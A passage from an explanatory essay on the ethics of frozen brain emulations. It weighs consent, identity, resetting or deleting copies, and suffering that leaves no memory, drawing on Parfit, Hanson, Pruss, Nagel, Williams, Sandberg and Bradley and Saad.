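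Promises are harder than blame because they have to guide later action. Parfit described taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. If he solved a practical problem during that half-hour, he would have to write his decision in a letter to himself and leave it where he would see it, as if he were dealing with another person.

An emulation with frozen strengths would need such a letter for every promise it made after the scan, and someone to make sure it read the letter. Promises the original made before the scan, such as a promise to a friend never to reveal a secret, would be far more secure, because the emulation would remember them in every run. Someone about to be scanned might therefore decide in advance what their copies would and would not do, and practise those commitments until keeping them was a habit.

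The emulation could probably consent to what was about to happen. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people must be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information to make a decision for themselves. Someone who can retain it only for a short time may still qualify. Operators could explain a two-hour run, answer questions and get meaningful consent.

Consent to a long series of runs is more doubtful. People who agree to a tiring job learn what it is like and can quit after a week, but an emulation with frozen strengths would never learn this. If the operators asked it from the same saved state before every run, it would probably give the same answer each time, knowing no more about the work than it did at first. They could also choose a state in which it was likely to agree. Showing it recordings of earlier runs would help, particularly any in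 which it had asked to stop.

The original could consent before the scan instead, but a thought experiment by Hayworth shows the weakness of this. A researcher tells a volunteer, John, that a machine will copy him and that one of the two Johns will then be jabbed with a pin. John reasons that it makes no difference which. After the copying, the John who is about to be jabbed is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this to show that people are illogical about the self. It also shows that someone can agree in advance to something that the copy who undergoes it will mind very much.

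The short story *Lena* (2021), by the writer known as qntm, presents an extreme case of the problem. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. The researcher who was scanned was pleased to take part, so each copy wakes up willing to cooperate, and people around the world put copies to work. He later wants all the copies deleted, but each new one still wakes up as willing as he was on the day of the scan.

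IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that an ethics committee consent on behalf of digital minds that cannot yet do so, as hospital committees do for some patients. For frozen copies, a committee would have a clear advantage over the copy itself because its members could remember the previous runs. The committee would work less well if the employer appointed its members.

### Forgetting a party

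Robin Hanson compares the end of a short run to forgetting a party. He developed the comparison in a blog post, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, and repeated it in a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* In the talk, he asks the audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that will stop them from ever remembering it. Towards the end of the evening, they could think that they are about to die, since tomorrow's person will remember none of this, or that they will go on tomorrow and simply won't recall the party.

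Spurs, the copies made for one short task, would face the same choice. Hanson predicts that they will see themselves as part of a larger person who will not remember this part. He says they will think this way because it helps them get along, and he does not claim that they will be right.

The prediction is plausible partly because of who would be copied. As Slate Star Codex points out in a review of Hanson's book, people who accept the comparison will volunteer for short-lived work and outcompete those who don't. So a million cheerful spurs would not be evidence that ending one is harmless, because they would have been copied from people who already believed it.

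People do have evenings like Hanson's. Heavy drinking and some drugs can cause a temporary loss of memory similar to transient global amnesia, according to Huang's *Transient Global Amnesia*. *My hour of memoryless lucidity* (Neyman, 2024) describes the hour after sedation for dental surgery, which Neyman spent in conversation, completely lucid but with almost no short-term memory. Neyman found the experience fascinating and not frightening, but the person who writes such an account is always the one who carried on afterwards.

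The brain that was at the party wakes up the next morning, whereas the spur's run stops and the person who continues never did the spur's task. An argument by the philosopher Pruss (2020) makes this difference look smaller. Suppose someone splits into two people who live side by side. Now suppose one of them jumps forward in time straight after the split and arrives only when the other has died. The two lives no longer overlap, but that change of timing should not alter who anybody is.

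By the same reasoning, forgetting an evening at a party is a kind of branching. One branch runs from the start of the party to the end of the night, and the other runs from the start of the party into the next day. Both use the same brain, one after the other. Pruss considers this a serious problem for memory theories of identity, since few people think that forgetting an evening splits them in two. Someone who accepts a memory theory therefore has little reason to treat a forgotten party and a deleted spur differently. Someone who thinks identity depends on having the same living brain can still say that the party-goer survives and the spur dies.

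Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued about a similar case, in which someone copies themselves and has the copy ended after a couple of hours. One asked where killing begins, since perfectly erasing someone's last two hours has the same result as deleting them and restoring a backup, or making a copy and quickly deleting it. Another replied that memories are not a person, any more than a screenshot is a video game. The second reader argued that deleting a running copy destroys a whole working mind, and that if that mind asks to continue, nobody else is entitled to refuse.

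A third reader thought two hours could be enough to turn a copy against the plan. The copy would know that the original intended to destroy whatever made it different, and might come to see the original as an enemy. It might also have a religious revelation and want a different life. Ending the copy might then be killing it without consent. Someone replied that the original could just ask the copy, which would take ten seconds.

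A revelation could not permanently change a copy whose synaptic strengths were frozen. The copy might be overwhelmed for a few minutes, but it would soon return to the convictions it had when it was scanned. This removes the worry that it would become somebody else, but it could still object in the moment, and operators who waited for it to forget its objection would be taking advantage of its condition.

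### What a reset takes away

How much an emulation loses at the end of a run depends on what it had managed to keep.

| What the operators do | Loss with frozen wiring | Loss with frozen strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run and save everything, including activity | None | None |
| Reset after eight hours | A day's memories and learning | The last few minutes |
| Reset after ten years | Ten years of memories, skills and friendships | The last few minutes |
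| End one copy while others continue | What only that copy had learned, and its future | The last few minutes, and its future |
| End every copy and delete the scan | Everything | Everything |

Hanson's comparison of ending a copy to forgetting a party works best when the copy has run only briefly. Nobody would compare losing ten years to forgetting a party, and an emulation with frozen wiring could marry in that time. But because its connection strengths are frozen, after ten years it would still hold only a few minutes of memory that the saved file lacked, so by that measure the comparison never gets worse. If death is bad because it destroys memories, ending such a copy would hardly be bad at all.

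In his 1970 essay *Death*, Thomas Nagel argued instead that death is bad mainly because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had. A person with severe amnesia can still enjoy tomorrow's breakfast, and killing him would take it away. By this reasoning, ending a contented copy with frozen strengths causes it a loss that Hanson's party-goer never suffers. If the copy were immediately restarted from the saved file, someone would still enjoy the breakfast, but whether that would be the same person depends on the theory of identity.

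One commenter on Overcoming Bias cared instead about continuing his projects, and had no interest in a distant future self who could not do so. A spur that has finished its only task leaves no project of its own unfinished, and the original will carry on with the others. But if operators reset a copy halfway through writing a poem, the poem would be lost unless the copy had written down enough for its successor to finish it.

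Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) reviews the ethics of emulating animals and people. He explained in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that many ethical systems have trouble with a being that others can stop, delete and restore, because they assume that death is permanent. BioEdge questions whether constantly deleting copies respects their dignity, even if an identical one survives. The concern is partly that someone who deletes a hundred copies a day might find it hard to keep seeing the next one as a person.

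### Suffering that leaves no memory

A copy's welfare does not depend on what it will remember. In 2010, Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad film clips to five people with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage, then asked them what they remembered and how they felt. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen but stayed sad well after that. Happy clips had a similar effect.

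An emulation with frozen connection strengths might stay in a mood after forgetting what caused it, because a mood can last as a pattern of activity sustained by slow chemical signals. If an operator upset it at 9:00, it could still be miserable at 9:30 without knowing why. Telling it the reason might help briefly, and a reset would end the mood at once.

The emulation would also be bad at protecting itself. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported hiding a pin in his hand when he greeted a woman with amnesia. She soon forgot the jab, but when he next offered his hand she pulled hers back and couldn't properly explain why. Some part of her brain had learned to avoid the hand. An emulation with frozen connection strengths couldn't learn this, so it would keep shaking the hand and would rely on other people to notice that someone was hurting it.

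Live Science reports that Sandberg discusses people who might volunteer for a painful run on the understanding that the operators would delete it afterwards. The volunteer who continues would remember no pain, but Bernard Williams's 1970 essay *The Self and the Future* gives a reason to doubt that this makes the arrangement harmless. If someone tells me that I will be tortured tomorrow, and that I will first lose all my memories, I am still afraid of the torture, and I now fear the memory loss too. Losing the memory afterwards would be no more comfort to the copy while the pain lasts.

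Repetition makes this worse. If a run contains an hour of distress and the operators start it a thousand times, the runs contain a thousand hours of distress in total, though no copy knew about more than one. Some philosophers doubt that identical runs add up in this way. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that they do, because running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience. In practice, small differences in the copies' surroundings would usually make their experiences differ anyway.

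Frozen strengths would keep an emulation from developing a lasting trauma, becoming addicted or growing bitter, but they would also keep it from healing. If the scan took place a month after the original's wife had died, the emulation would remain a month into its grief for as long as it ran. A death after the scan would be news to the emulation every time somebody mentioned it, and the people around it would have to keep deciding whether to do so. If only the wiring were frozen, grief could probably fade, since the emulation could still form new memories and associations.

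Because nobody can be sure whether an emulation feels anything, Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, recommends assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. The rule also covers frozen copies. They would be unable to learn, but nothing about that suggests they would feel less pain.

Freezing an emulation's wiring could itself wrong the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that erases the memories of an emulation called Emma, rolls her back to earlier states whenever her work declines, and splits her into short-lived copies to solve small problems. They list ten ways the company may wrong her, including destroying her, deceiving her, and wrongfully stunting her development. The company stunts Emma by repeatedly undoing what she learns, and freezing her connection strengths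 would prevent her from learning it at all.

Whether running a frozen emulation wrongs anyone depends partly on what the builders could have done instead. If nobody knows how to simulate lasting plasticity, the choice is between a frozen emulation and none, and the person being scanned might reasonably prefer to exist in that form for an afternoon. If the builders have a working model of plasticity and switch it off because a worker who never changes is easier to manage, they are denying the emulation an ability it could have had. The original's consent would count for a good deal if the run lasted a day, but for much less if the run had no end, because the original couldn't know what they were agreeing to and the emulation could never learn enough to withdraw that consent.
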